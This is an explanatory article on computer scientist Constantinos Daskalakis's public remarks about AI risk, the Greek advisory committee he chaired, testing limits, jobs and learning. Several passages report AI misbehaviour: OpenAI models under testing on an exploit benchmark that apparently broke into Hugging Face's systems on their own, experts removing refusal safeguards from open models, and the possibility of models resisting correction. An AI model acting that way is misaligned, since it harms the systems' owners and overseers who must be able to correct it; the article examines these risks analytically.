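# Constantinos Daskalakis on the risks and governance of artificial intelligence

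## Who Daskalakis is and where he has spoken about AI

Constantinos Daskalakis (born in Athens in 1981) is a Greek theoretical computer scientist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He studies what computers can and cannot do efficiently, especially in problems from game theory, economics and machine learning. He chaired the committee that advised the Greek prime minister on artificial intelligence (AI), and he speaks about AI to general audiences, mostly in Greek. He made his most detailed published remarks on its risks in a September 2026 interview with the Athens-Macedonian News Agency, where he called unpredictable behaviour by AI systems a present danger and the loss of human control over them a hypothetical one.

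Daskalakis earned his first degree at the National Technical University of Athens and his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where he finished in 2008 under Christos Papadimitriou. He worked at Microsoft Research before joining MIT, where he holds the Avanessians chair in electrical engineering and computer science, according to Greek Reporter (2023). In 2018 the International Mathematical Union gave him the Nevanlinna Prize, its award for mathematical work in the information sciences.

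### The Nash equilibrium result

Daskalakis made his name with work on games, which in economics are situations where several parties each make a choice and what each one gains depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each move at random a third of the time, because a player who favours rock gives the other a reason to favour paper. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise, but his proof gave no quick way to find one.

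Daskalakis, Papadimitriou and Paul Goldberg showed why a Nash equilibrium is so hard to compute quickly. The problem is like searching a building in which every room has at most two doors, starting from a room with only one. The visitor's route never branches and can never run into itself, so it must end in another room with one door. Finding that room can take a long time, because a short set of rules can describe an enormous building. With 100 binary digits, one can number about 10^30 rooms, and the visitor may have to walk through a large share of them. Computer scientists call the class of problems with this structure PPAD. The three researchers proved that computing a Nash equilibrium to high precision is as hard as any problem in the class, so a fast method for equilibria would give a fast method for all the others.

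This matters to economists because they use equilibria to predict behaviour. If a computer cannot find the equilibrium of a large game in a reasonable time, economists have less reason to expect that people in a market will reach it.

Press accounts tend to state the theorem too strongly. Protothema's *Greek MIT professor says country must get ready for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) credits him with proving that no efficient algorithm exists. He and his colleagues proved only that none exists unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient algorithm. The theorem does not deal with neural networks, and none of his reported remarks on AI depends on it. His 2026 estimate that methods for fully certifying language models are unlikely to appear was an expert's judgement rather than a proof.

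### Learning from incomplete data

A second line of his research, on correcting bias in data, is closer to what he says in public. Suppose someone wants to know the average height of a population but has measurements only for people who met a minimum height for a job. The plain average of those measurements will be too high, and collecting more of them will not fix this. In 2018 Daskalakis, Themis Gouleakis, Christos Tzamos and Manolis Zampetakis solved a general version of this problem. They assumed that the data follow a bell curve in many dimensions, but that the analyst sees only the points inside some region and does not know how many are missing. Their method efficiently recovers the centre and spread of the original curve, as long as the region is not vanishingly small and the analyst can check whether any given point would have fallen inside it. They also proved that no useful estimate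 is possible if the analyst cannot make that check.

Daskalakis explained the problem in lay terms in a lecture at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, which 7wData's *The Greek Guru of Artificial Intelligence Predicts Our Future* reports. He asked why a self-driving Tesla had hit a truck stopped in the left lane, and suggested that the training data may have contained no such cases because vehicles rarely stall there. He also described a 3D-printed turtle that MIT students had designed to fool a leading image-recognition program, which took it for a gun. He said researchers were still looking for ways to protect algorithms against such attacks.

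### The systems he talks about

His earlier examples came from image recognition and self-driving cars, but by 2026 he was talking mainly about large language models. These are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values (parameters). Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and they answer by generating text. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Language models are a type of generative AI, the term for systems that produce text, images, code or other content.

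An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It plans a series of steps, uses digital tools, and writes and runs code with little human involvement. Skai.gr's *Δασκαλάκης* (2026), an account of the September interview, adds that agents can work with one another.

Companies keep some models on their own computers and let customers use them only through a service. An open model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Safeguards are meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests or to limit what it can do. A company can monitor how customers use its service and tighten the safeguards there, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's machine. The interview *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης* (Ζαφειροπούλου, 2026) describes the bypassing of safeguards, in paraphrase, as a particular worry with open models.

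### The Greek advisory committee

Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis announced a High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 19 October 2023. The press release, as quoted by Greek City Times, cited the technology's "geometric progress" as the reason. The committee's own report dates its formation to October 2023, while the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* gives November. The Prime Minister's formal decision, *Σύσταση, συγκρότηση και λειτουργία Συμβουλευτικής Επιτροπής για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, is dated 16 January 2024 and took effect on publication the next day. By then the subcommittees had been meeting weekly for more than two months.

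The decision names Daskalakis as chair, with ten other members from fields that include computer science, philosophy, constitutional law and venture capital. As chair he convened the committee, set its topics and coordinated its work. The members were unpaid. They were to identify areas in which Greece had an advantage, suggest how to combine ethical and regulatory rules with innovation, promote Greek positions in the European debate on AI rules, and propose protections against inequalities and risks. The committee only advised the prime minister and had no power to make or enforce rules. At the outset Daskalakis also spoke of bringing Greece into international AI initiatives. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency trade site, quotes the remark but describes him only as "a team member".

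The committee's main product was a report, *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2024). DataGuidance's *Greece* dates its release to 25 November 2024, and Protothema's *Six flagship projects for Artificial Intelligence in Greece* (2024) reports that the members presented it to Mitsotakis the same day. The committee had interviewed more than 20 government and state officials and more than 30 company founders and corporate representatives, and surveyed 21 start-ups with Greek ties.

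The report is above all a development plan. It proposes six flagship programmes:

- central units for public data and AI strategy
- a graduate school and research institute for AI
- an online platform for AI education
- support for start-ups, including computing power
- a shared collection of data on Greek language and culture
- a world forum on AI ethics, with an observatory for AI's effects on democracy

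Its introduction uses the word "existential" to describe the strategy's importance to Greece, not a risk from AI. The dangers it lists are growing inequality, social fractures and the erosion of democracy. The document's eight guiding principles include human oversight suited to each kind of system, transparency, and cooperation between states, which it says is needed because no single state can regulate AI effectively.

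The case for the language programme reflects Daskalakis's interest in skewed data. Developers draw much of their training text from the internet, where English and American material dominates, so the leading models do markedly worse in Greek. Daskalakis and colleagues also argue that a clinical tool trained on western European patients is likely to be less accurate for patients from south-eastern Europe. Such biases, they add, tend to persist even after developers try to remove them, and can grow when new models learn from the output of old ones. They propose to collect better Greek data and use it to adapt existing models or train new ones.

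The report also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, and safe harbours, which shield them from liability for real-world tests under set conditions. It is uncertain how far these proposals express the chair's personal views, since he signed the report with ten co-authors and dozens of people contributed.

He no longer holds the post. Skai.gr and Ζαφειροπούλου both called him the committee's former chair on 20 September 2026, but neither says when he left. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *High Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), still described the committee in the present tense in July 2025 but didn't name a chair.

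### Public remarks from 2018 to 2026

His earliest dated remarks on AI in this report are from May 2018, when he told a summit in Athens that AI "is coming, but has not arrived yet". Protothema reports that he asked Greeks to become familiar with algorithms and listed unreliability, political manipulation, social bias and loss of privacy among the technology's shortcomings. He dismissed talk of a war between humans and machines. Four years later he gave an online talk on why AI systems fail, and a summary of it survives as Athens Science Festival's *How does Artificial Intelligence fail and what can we do about it?* (2022). The moderator, Marily Nika of Google, later contributed to the committee's report.

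In July 2025 Daskalakis appeared on stage with Mitsotakis. Protothema's *Mitsotakis* (2025) leads with the prime minister's remarks on better government through AI, so it says less about Daskalakis. In June 2026, LiFO's *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης* (2026) and Euro2day's *Daskalakis* covered a public discussion at the Athens Conservatory, where LiFO's editor-in-chief, Yannis Pantazopoulos, interviewed him. A week later, iefimerida.gr's *Δασκαλάκης -ΜΙΤ* (2026) reported his call for Greece to move from digitising its services to using AI in them. The journalist Alekos Lidorikis conducted the September interview.

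| Date | Occasion and format | Subject | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Speech at a summit, Niarchos Foundation Cultural Center, Athens | Preparing Greece for AI | Protothema |
| Undated | Lecture, Aristotle University of Thessaloniki | Reliability, incomplete data, moral dilemmas | 7wData |
| 6 March 2022 | Online talk, Athens Science Festival | Why AI fails, and possible remedies | Athens Science Festival |
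| 18 July 2025 | Conversation with the prime minister, "Greeks in AI" conference | AI in government | Protothema |
| June 2026 (report of 10 June) | Public interview, The Upfront Initiative, Athens Conservatory | Work, skills and dependence on AI | LiFO, Euro2day |
| June 2026 (report of 17 June) | Remarks in a press report | Research and "smart" public services in Greece | iefimerida.gr |
| September 2026 (reports of 20 September) | Interview, Athens-Macedonian News Agency | Unpredictable behaviour, agents, cyberattacks, safeguards | Skai.gr, Ζαφειροπούλου |

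These are not all the occasions on which he has spoken about AI, and the years 2023 to 2025 in particular may hold more.

### How reliable the record is

Reporters paraphrased most of these remarks, and coverage of the September interview shows how much the meaning can change. Skai.gr quotes Daskalakis directly as calling the risk of losing control of a system "still hypothetical" and the risk of unpredictable or unwanted behaviour "already real". HuffPost Greece published the same interview, by Zachioti (2026), as *Δασκαλάκης (ΜΙΤ): Ο κίνδυνος να χάσει ο άνθρωπος τον έλεγχο*. Its headline attributes the opposite view to him, that the danger of humans losing control is real and not hypothetical. The headline of iefimerida.gr's *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης* (2026) matches the quotation, mentioning only unpredictable or unwanted behaviour.

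The reports also differ, though less, on his view of certification, meaning a guarantee, established before use, that a system will behave as required within stated conditions. Skai.gr reports that he thinks methods to certify language models completely are unlikely to exist in future. In Ζαφειροπούλου's shorter version, complete certification is impossible. That is a stronger claim because it rules out every possible method, whereas Skai.gr's version is a forecast that a new method could overturn. Skai.gr's more cautious wording is the safer guide to his position, though it is also a paraphrase. Agreement between these outlets adds little support for either version, since they all worked from one agency interview.

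Euro2day's English text carries a notice that AI translated it from Greek. The translation has Daskalakis saying that today's AI gives us "a 'bulk' of intelligence", and it is unclear what he meant. The festival's page for the 2022 talk has a summary by the organisers instead of a transcript. English-language coverage also gets basic facts wrong. Protothema calls him Cretan-born, although he was born in Athens.

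## Unpredictable behaviour, misuse and loss of control

In his September 2026 interview, Daskalakis distinguished loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, from unpredictable behaviour, in which a model acts in ways its makers or users neither foresaw nor wanted. Skai.gr quotes him as calling loss of control "still hypothetical" and unpredictable behaviour "already real". The interview followed resignations by AI researchers and public warnings from technology executives, which had revived the question of whether AI was advancing faster than its makers and governments could control it.

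HuffPost Greece reversed his view in its headline by applying the verdict of his second sentence to the subject of his first. The two sentences are adjacent in the agency's text. Even the automatic summary on the same HuffPost page links the real dangers to unpredictable behaviour. Flight.com.gr, a Greek defence site, published the text under the agency's byline, with the same quotation as Skai.gr.

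### From unpredictability to use

Daskalakis described the large neural networks behind the leaps in AI of the past fifteen years as extremely complex and "extremely capable but also unpredictable". He considers this unpredictability inherent in how they learn and operate.

A programmer writes the rules that a conventional program follows, and can usually trace a wrong result back to one of them. The developer of a neural network instead writes a training procedure, which adjusts billions of parameters until the network's output fits the training examples. Nobody chooses the individual values, and nobody can simply read them to find out how the network will respond to a request unlike anything in its training.

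Daskalakis had been making a related point for years, though he used to blame data more, as in his explanation of the Tesla crash. According to the Athens Science Festival summary of his 2022 talk, AI systems lack the reliability people expect for critical decisions, behave unpredictably in new environments, and reproduce stereotypes from their training data. The summary also says that ideas from mathematics and the social sciences could provide solutions.

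By 2026 he sounded less hopeful. Developers can try to fill a gap in the data or correct for it, as his own statistical work does, but they can't remove a property of the network that way. But the 2022 text is a short announcement by the organisers, so it is weak evidence that he changed his mind. The two positions are also compatible, since a researcher can expect to fix many particular failures and still doubt that anyone will be able to guarantee the whole system.

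Daskalakis said of generative systems such as large language models, "I don't think we will ever have methods to certify their reliability", according to TyposThes, a Thessaloniki news site that printed his answer in his own words. Skai.gr also reported this doubt as his opinion about the future, but limited it to complete certification.

He then said that the risk these models present has to do with their use. He did not explicitly connect this to his previous sentence, but the connection is easy to see. The risk from a system depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. If nobody can guarantee that failures will be rare, it is safer to limit the harm, which depends on what people let the system do.

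Someone could share his doubt about guarantees and still question this step. Regulators approve medicines based on trials, without proof that a drug will be safe for every patient. If tests could show that a language model fails rarely enough, the lack of a guarantee would matter less.

### How far testing can go

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no failures. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from Daskalakis.) If the tests are independent and the model fails each one with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. A higher failure rate would very probably have caused at least one failure, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.03%. This still allows about 300 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the developer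 would need about three million tests without a failure.

Daskalakis's argument implies that whether 300 failures are acceptable depends on the task. A research assistant who garbled 300 references in a million would be remarkably careful, but it would be disastrous for a model to give usable instructions for a weapon 300 times.

The limit also holds only if real use resembles the tests. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the tests left out, and the model fails on a tenth of those. It would then fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, more than three times the supposed limit, and another 10,000 tests of the old kind would not reveal the problem. Daskalakis and his colleagues faced the same difficulty in their work on incomplete data, but there they could assume the data followed a bell curve, whereas nobody has a comparably simple description of everything people might ask a language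 model.

Attackers make this worse because they look for the requests that the tests missed. Even an attacker with no skill at finding them could succeed by trying repeatedly. At a failure rate of 0.03%, 10,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

Testing alone, then, can't provide the kind of certificate that dangerous uses would need. But his "ever" also covers interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute. Even a full list of the function of each neuron, the network's basic unit, would leave open how huge numbers of neurons will act together on a request nobody has tried.

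A certificate also needs an exact statement of what the system must do. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, that statement fits in one line. "Dangerous help" is much harder to define precisely enough for a proof to rule it out, because the same paragraph of chemistry may be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another. Better interpretability would not remove this obstacle. Daskalakis's doubt is reasonable given the methods of 2026, but a forecast about all future methods is much less certain.

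### Searching, asking and refusing

Daskalakis imagined the same kind of model in different roles to show why its use matters. In the mildest case, someone asks it to search the scientific literature. At worst, he said, it may invent sources or distort the contents of real ones. He considers this damage relatively small and thinks users can contain it by checking the answers.

Users who check sources can catch an invented one fairly easily, because a search for the title finds nothing. A distorted account of a real source is harder to notice, because the reader has to open the source and compare. According to Euro2day, Daskalakis has said that people tend to trust generative AI even though it is not completely reliable. If a doctor relied on a distorted account of a study to choose a treatment, it could do more than minor damage.

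His next example is a request to design a biological weapon, where a correct answer would be dangerous. This is misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm. Daskalakis explained that the safeguards usually built into large language models try to detect such requests but do not fully protect against them. He added that experts can get round these safeguards, especially in an open model, where an attacker can change whatever makes it refuse. He concluded that such models are already dangerous even when they only answer questions.

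Misuse and unpredictability are connected, even though the person in the example wants exactly the answer that the model gives. When developers train a model to refuse, the refusal is also a behaviour of a neural network, so they can guarantee it no better than they can guarantee accurate references. The arithmetic of the 10,000 tests also applies to safeguards.

One objection to his conclusion is that anyone who obtained the instructions would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make a weapon. Some of the information may also be available in libraries. The danger from a model that only answers questions therefore depends on how much it adds to what a person could already do, which his example does not measure. However, the need for expertise to defeat a safeguard is less reassuring than it may seem, because one expert can alter an open model and pass the copy to people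 who couldn't have altered it themselves.

### Agents that act

An AI agent can cause harm without a person acting on its output. Someone who reads a bad answer can ignore it, but an agent that is free to write and run code may act on its own mistake before anyone has seen it, then build further steps on the result. A subheading in Skai.gr distinguishes a wrong answer from a dangerous action. Daskalakis said that the situation can become uncontrollable unless agents work behind strict barriers, in isolated environments off the internet.

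Isolation suits Daskalakis's argument because it does not require anyone to predict what the model will do. A computer with no network connection cannot send anything over the internet, whatever the agent on it tries to do. Engineers can inspect such a barrier far more easily than a neural network, so his doubt about certifying models does not rule out certifying parts of the systems they run on.

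But isolation makes agents much less useful. An agent that answers email or buys tickets needs the internet, and one that maintains a company's software needs access to that software. Each permission brings back part of the risk. Ζαφειροπούλου adds that the technology is moving into robots, cars and critical systems. Even a robot that works without the internet has to act on its surroundings to be useful.

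Daskalakis said that a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download, showed exactly the danger he meant. He attributed the attack to autonomous agents "of OpenAI", the company behind ChatGPT. He mentioned it in a single sentence, without citing a statement from either company.

Daskalakis's phrase "agents of OpenAI" could mean agents that OpenAI was running or agents that somebody else had built on its models. The attack was misuse if a person ordered it, but if the agents attacked while pursuing some other task, it was unpredictable behaviour and a much better example of what he was warning about. It would be relevant to loss of control only if people had tried to stop the agents and struggled to do so. His remark alone doesn't establish which of these happened, so the incident adds little to his argument without an account from OpenAI or Hugging Face.

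Daskalakis also argued that agents may do more than carry out simple instructions. In Ζαφειροπούλου's paraphrase, the models have learned from an enormous body of material, from computer code to classic works on strategy and politics, such as those of Sun Tzu and Machiavelli. As a result, she reports, they can develop complex strategies and work together in groups, for purposes that may be malicious or involve a misunderstanding with their users.

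This is a claim about ability. A historian who has read Machiavelli can describe how a prince deceives his rivals without wanting to deceive anyone, and similarly, a model that can write a deceptive plan does not necessarily tend to follow one. The ability still matters because a malicious user can supply the aim, and a badly worded instruction could do so by accident. Removing a few famous books from the training data would do little to remove this ability, since novels, histories and news reports are full of people who plan, bargain and deceive.

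Isolating each agent is less effective if the agents can exchange messages, because one that lacks a permission may get another to act for it. In Ζαφειροπούλου's account, cyberattacks are among the immediate risks, and slowing down a few companies would not be enough, partly because powerful open models are spreading.

### Is loss of control still hypothetical?

Daskalakis calls loss of control hypothetical but also warns that agents can make a situation uncontrollable. These statements are in some tension, probably because he had different scales in mind. If an agent damages files on one computer and the owner then unplugs it, the situation was briefly out of control, but people could still stop the system. Daskalakis used the Greek word "ουσιαστικά", which means "essentially" or "in substance", for the kind of loss he considers hypothetical. The agency's introduction changed this to a "complete"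 loss of control, and Skai.gr changed it to "complete and final". Both phrases are more extreme than his and make his reassurance sound narrower than it was. His own wording leaves the boundary vague, and his quoted remarks do not explain how one could tell that the risk had stopped being hypothetical.

Even if nobody has yet lost control of a system in this sense, it matters why. If safeguards are the reason, they might keep working as models improve. But if current models are only controllable because they cannot resist correction, developers will have to show again that people can control stronger ones. Daskalakis's low opinion of safeguards fits the second explanation better, but he does not say in his quoted remarks which is correct.

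Testing has limits here too, because a model that accepted correction in every test might still resist it in a situation the tests left out. If Daskalakis is right to doubt that reliability can be certified, it is harder to know how far away this hypothetical danger is.

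## Information, work and dependence on AI

Daskalakis has spoken about AI's effects on society since at least 2018, most fully at the Athens Conservatory in June 2026. According to Euro2day's machine-translated report, he began there by saying that the most widespread misconception about AI is that it appeared two years ago. He said people had been using AI for decades without noticing, for example in the algorithms that order posts on social media, and that ChatGPT let the public talk to generative AI directly.

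### Chatbots, feeds and fake news

Daskalakis thinks people trust chatbots too readily and often attribute human characteristics to them. He said that AI sometimes exceeds expectations as a tool for searching and processing knowledge and sometimes fails spectacularly, so he asks users to stay critical and vigilant.

That advice is hard to follow with a tool that usually works. Someone who has had fifty good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one. A language model can also present an invented source as smoothly as a real one, without the hesitation an unsure human adviser might show. And the tool saves no time if checking an answer takes as long as finding it unaided.

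Social media ranking algorithms use people's past behaviour to predict how likely a user is to click on, watch or reply to each post, and put the posts with the highest scores first. Clicks, views and replies show that a post held someone's attention, but not whether the person was glad to have seen it. Daskalakis spoke of potentially addictive effects and mentioned US court rulings on the addiction that large companies' platforms can cause. Euro2day does not name the cases. Such rulings settle what a company owes to particular people, and are weaker evidence of how many users are harmed.

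A feed can be addictive while working exactly as its makers intended. Certification, which Daskalakis doubts anyone will achieve for language models, would not solve this problem, because a company could certify that its algorithm maximises viewing time and still have a harmful product. The company would have to change what the algorithm is designed to maximise.

Daskalakis's clearest reported remarks on deliberate misinformation date from May 2018, when, according to Protothema, he listed among the threats to democracy the manipulation of algorithms for political reasons and the generation of fake news "to influence individuals and masses". People still had to write most fake news themselves then. Stamoulou (2020) reports in *MIT Professor Constantinos Daskalakis* that he considered progress in composing text only moderate when he lectured at the Eugenides Foundation in January 2020. Language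 models have since made fluent false text very easy to produce, which makes his 2018 warning more pressing now.

The committee Daskalakis chaired proposed an observatory for AI's effects on democracy. In the press reports of his talks, he does not mention deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) or interference in a particular election, though he may have discussed both on other occasions.

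His own remedy is education. In the 2020 lecture he called for computer science classes in elementary school and said that nobody can be considered "a responsible citizen" without knowing how algorithms work. Such classes could teach people why a feed is so absorbing, but a general understanding of ranking doesn't show them why one particular post came first, and they would still have to check whether a language model's claims are true. Education is also slow, since a child who started school in 2020 is still too young to vote.

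### Which jobs are exposed

At the Conservatory, Daskalakis predicted that AI would significantly raise productivity in the near future. He said it already let programmers produce code much faster, and that people widely used it to process text and search the literature. He expects AI systems to take over many repetitive, uncreative tasks, and decisions to become automated or "hybrid", made by people and machines together.

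To use an example that is not Daskalakis's, a bank could let a system approve the clear loan applications and pass the doubtful ones to an employee. The employee is a useful check only if she sometimes disagrees with the system. If people trust AI as readily as Daskalakis says, an employee with hundreds of recommendations to review will probably overturn very few, and the system will in effect make decisions that were meant to be hybrid.

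He said that who wins and who loses will depend on many factors. He expects gains for large companies that integrate the technology well and for companies that understand people and their customers' needs more deeply. He considers repetitive jobs without a creative or human element the most vulnerable. This leaves open what happens to employees of the companies that gain, which could use their higher productivity to expand and hire, or to produce the same amount with fewer people.

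American evidence from late 2026 fits part of his prediction. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs sees AI holding down employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry. Much customer service involves answering the same questions repeatedly, which fits the prediction. But it also involves talking to people, and that human element has not protected these jobs.

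Graphic design and marketing are harder to reconcile with his view. Design is creative work in the ordinary sense, and marketing depends on knowing what customers want, the strength he expects will make companies succeed.

One could defend his prediction by looking at tasks instead of whole occupations. A designer who spends most of the week resizing banners and producing slight variations of a logo does mostly repetitive work, even though the job is called creative. This defense is plausible, but it makes the prediction difficult to test. If every task that AI takes over is counted as repetitive afterwards, no evidence could contradict him. For a fair test, someone would have to sort tasks into creative and repetitive ones before anyone knew which of them AI could do, and Goldman's list of occupations does not provide that.

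Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Builders gained these jobs because technology companies want more buildings, regardless of whether the builders' work is creative. Daskalakis's rule covers the work AI can replace but omits the demand for workers that AI creates.

Companies have attributed few layoffs to AI. Goldman counts 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on the reasons companies give. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may prefer not to mention it.

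Counting layoffs could also miss most of the effect. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) covers a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to people employers never hired, rather than to layoffs. Employment can shrink without dismissals if companies don't replace people who retire or leave.

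The study supports the general idea that office work is exposed, but it identifies AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom could explain some of the gap, and the size of the gap depends on which earlier years set the trend. The figures also combine creative and repetitive office jobs, so they can't show whether Daskalakis drew the line between them in the right place.

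They do suggest that he left out an important group of people who lose out. He spoke of vulnerable jobs, which suggests people who may lose the jobs they have. If companies mainly stop hiring, much of the harm falls on people looking for their first office job. Junior employees have traditionally learned a profession by doing its routine work, such as checking figures and writing first drafts. A company that gives this work to AI saves money now, but in ten years it may be short of experienced people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

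All of this evidence is American, but Daskalakis was speaking in Athens. A far larger share of workers in Greece are in tourism and small family businesses than in the United States.

### Does AI make people "more foolish"?

Daskalakis warned at the Conservatory that people could become "more foolish" by surrendering to the use of AI for everything they create. The translation of this warning matches Euro2day's Greek original. LiFO, which co-organised the event, shortened the condition in its headline to "if we surrender to it" and wrote in its summary that the danger comes from uncritical use. These versions differ in substance, because a writer could use AI for every text and still question each line.

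All three present the harm as conditional. A month later LiFO interviewed Georgios Chalkiadakis, a professor at the Technical University of Crete, under the unconditional headline "AI will make us all more stupid". The two men's views may be closer than the headlines suggest, since LiFO's introduction to the interview mentions the danger of uncontrolled use.

In 2020, as Stamoulou reports, Daskalakis wanted AI to relieve the brain of trivial tasks, such as calculations, and free it for more creative work. That division of labour was easy to keep while computers wrote poorly. By 2026 they could draft an essay or design a poster in seconds, and his warning was about the creative work he had expected AI to leave to people.

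A remark he made in April 2024 at the Delphi Economic Forum, an annual conference in Greece, helps explain the concern. infocom.gr (2024) quotes him as saying that generative AI is trained to produce a "distribution" of its material, that the interest lies at the limits of this distribution, and that a human ultimately makes the choice. The site printed the everyday Greek word for handing things out, but he probably meant a statistical distribution, which describes which outputs are common and which are rare. On that reading, someone who accepts a model's first suggestion will usually get something typical, and has to push the model or depart from it to get anything unusual.

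This would explain why the work becomes duller. For the person to become more foolish, their skills must also weaken, or never develop, for lack of practice.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. A photo caption in George Athanassakos's newspaper column *AI will eventually lead to a more extreme society* describes a Microsoft paper, probably this one, as arguing that AI can reduce people's critical thinking capabilities. But participants only reported how much they had thought about particular tasks, and the survey did not test their abilities. People may also think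 less about easy tasks, for which they trust the AI more.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues, provides stronger evidence from an experiment. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics. Some had only their notes and textbooks, some could also use a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had a version that teachers had helped to design, which gave hints instead of answers. All of them then took an exam without AI.

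| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with textbooks only | Exam score, compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the solution. They did not notice that they had learned less, which makes the problem harder to correct. This is close to what Daskalakis fears. But the hints removed most of the harm, so that harm came from how students used the chatbot.

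AI can also improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of teaching physics to 194 Harvard students. Each student studied one topic in a class built around group problem-solving and another at home with an AI tutor, which the researchers had instructed to go one step at a time. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and typically in less time. They took the tests right after the lessons, so the results don't show how much they remembered months later.

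The two experiments support Daskalakis's conditional warning better than they support the claim that AI makes everyone more stupid. But they tested students learning something new over a few lessons, whereas he was speaking of people who hand over all their creative work, perhaps for years. Both also used models from 2023. Models in 2026 make fewer mistakes on school mathematics, so students have even less reason to work through problems themselves.

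### Skills and a "two-speed" society

Daskalakis expects adaptability, technological understanding, empathy, creativity and critical thinking to matter more. He also said that human contact may become more valuable than it is today, and that people need to redefine what makes them unique. In July 2026 he took up a similar theme at a festival of mathematics and music in Chania, where he called humanism a "compass" for how we use AI, according to a news.makedonias.gr headline.

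Human contact could well become more valuable if it becomes rarer, but someone has to be willing to pay for it. Customers may prefer to speak to a person and still choose the company that charges less because it uses a chatbot. Creativity is a weak guide to careers for the same reason, given what Goldman reports about graphic designers. The case for critical thinking is stronger, because somebody has to catch an unreliable system's mistakes. Lee and colleagues' survey suggests that people who trust AI make less effort to do so.

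Daskalakis has called for technological understanding more consistently than for any other skill. In 2018 he wanted Greeks to become familiar with algorithms, in 2020 he wanted children to study computer science, and by the time he spoke at Delphi he wanted "the whole population" to be familiar with AI. He also said there that he is "not a pessimist" and just likes to raise objections sometimes.

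His last concern at the Conservatory was inequality. He said that countries can avoid a "two-speed" society and economy only if everyone has access to AI, which depends on policy and on investment by governments and businesses. Athanassakos's headline predicts a more extreme division into haves and have-nots, whereas Daskalakis treats the division as still preventable.

Access in his sense has to mean more than being able to use a chatbot. His committee found that the leading models do markedly worse in Greek, so a Greek speaker can pay the same price as an English speaker and get worse service. The changes he forecasts for companies also work against equality, because a large company can afford to rebuild its procedures around AI, while a small shop with the same subscription may use it only to write emails.

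In the Turkish experiment, students with the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than those with only textbooks. If well-funded schools buy carefully designed tutors and the others tell their pupils to use whatever is free, the gap between their pupils could grow even though all of them have access to AI.

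## Regulation, slowing down and how other academics differ

The heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development in the days before Daskalakis's September 2026 interview appeared. He argued that a slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic would not be enough, because powerful open models are already available and people can use them for cyberattacks. This argument is convincing for models anyone can download today, but less so for stronger, unreleased models.

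### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026), he was worried about cyberattacks, bioterrorism and swarms of AI agents. LiFO reported on 13 September that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also favoured slowing down, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call.

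These men run competing companies. *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ*, in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, asks whether they want to contain the risk or deal with urgent problems at their own firms. It traces the alarm to a hacking incident and describes the model involved as defective after failed training, rather than too clever.

In the interview, Daskalakis mentioned an attack on Hugging Face, probably the one described in the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems find and exploit security flaws. During the test, they began to act on their own and broke into Hugging Face's systems. By this account, nobody ordered the attack, so it was unpredictable behaviour rather than misuse, which supports his warning about agents.

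It fits his argument about pace less well. The models came from a leading company, and slowing down to improve its test environment might have prevented the attack.

### Would slowing down help?

In Ζαφειροπούλου's paraphrase, Daskalakis counts cyberattacks among the immediate and documented risks because part of the technology has already spread widely. Nobody can take back the open models that people have downloaded, so attackers would keep these tools even if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work tomorrow.

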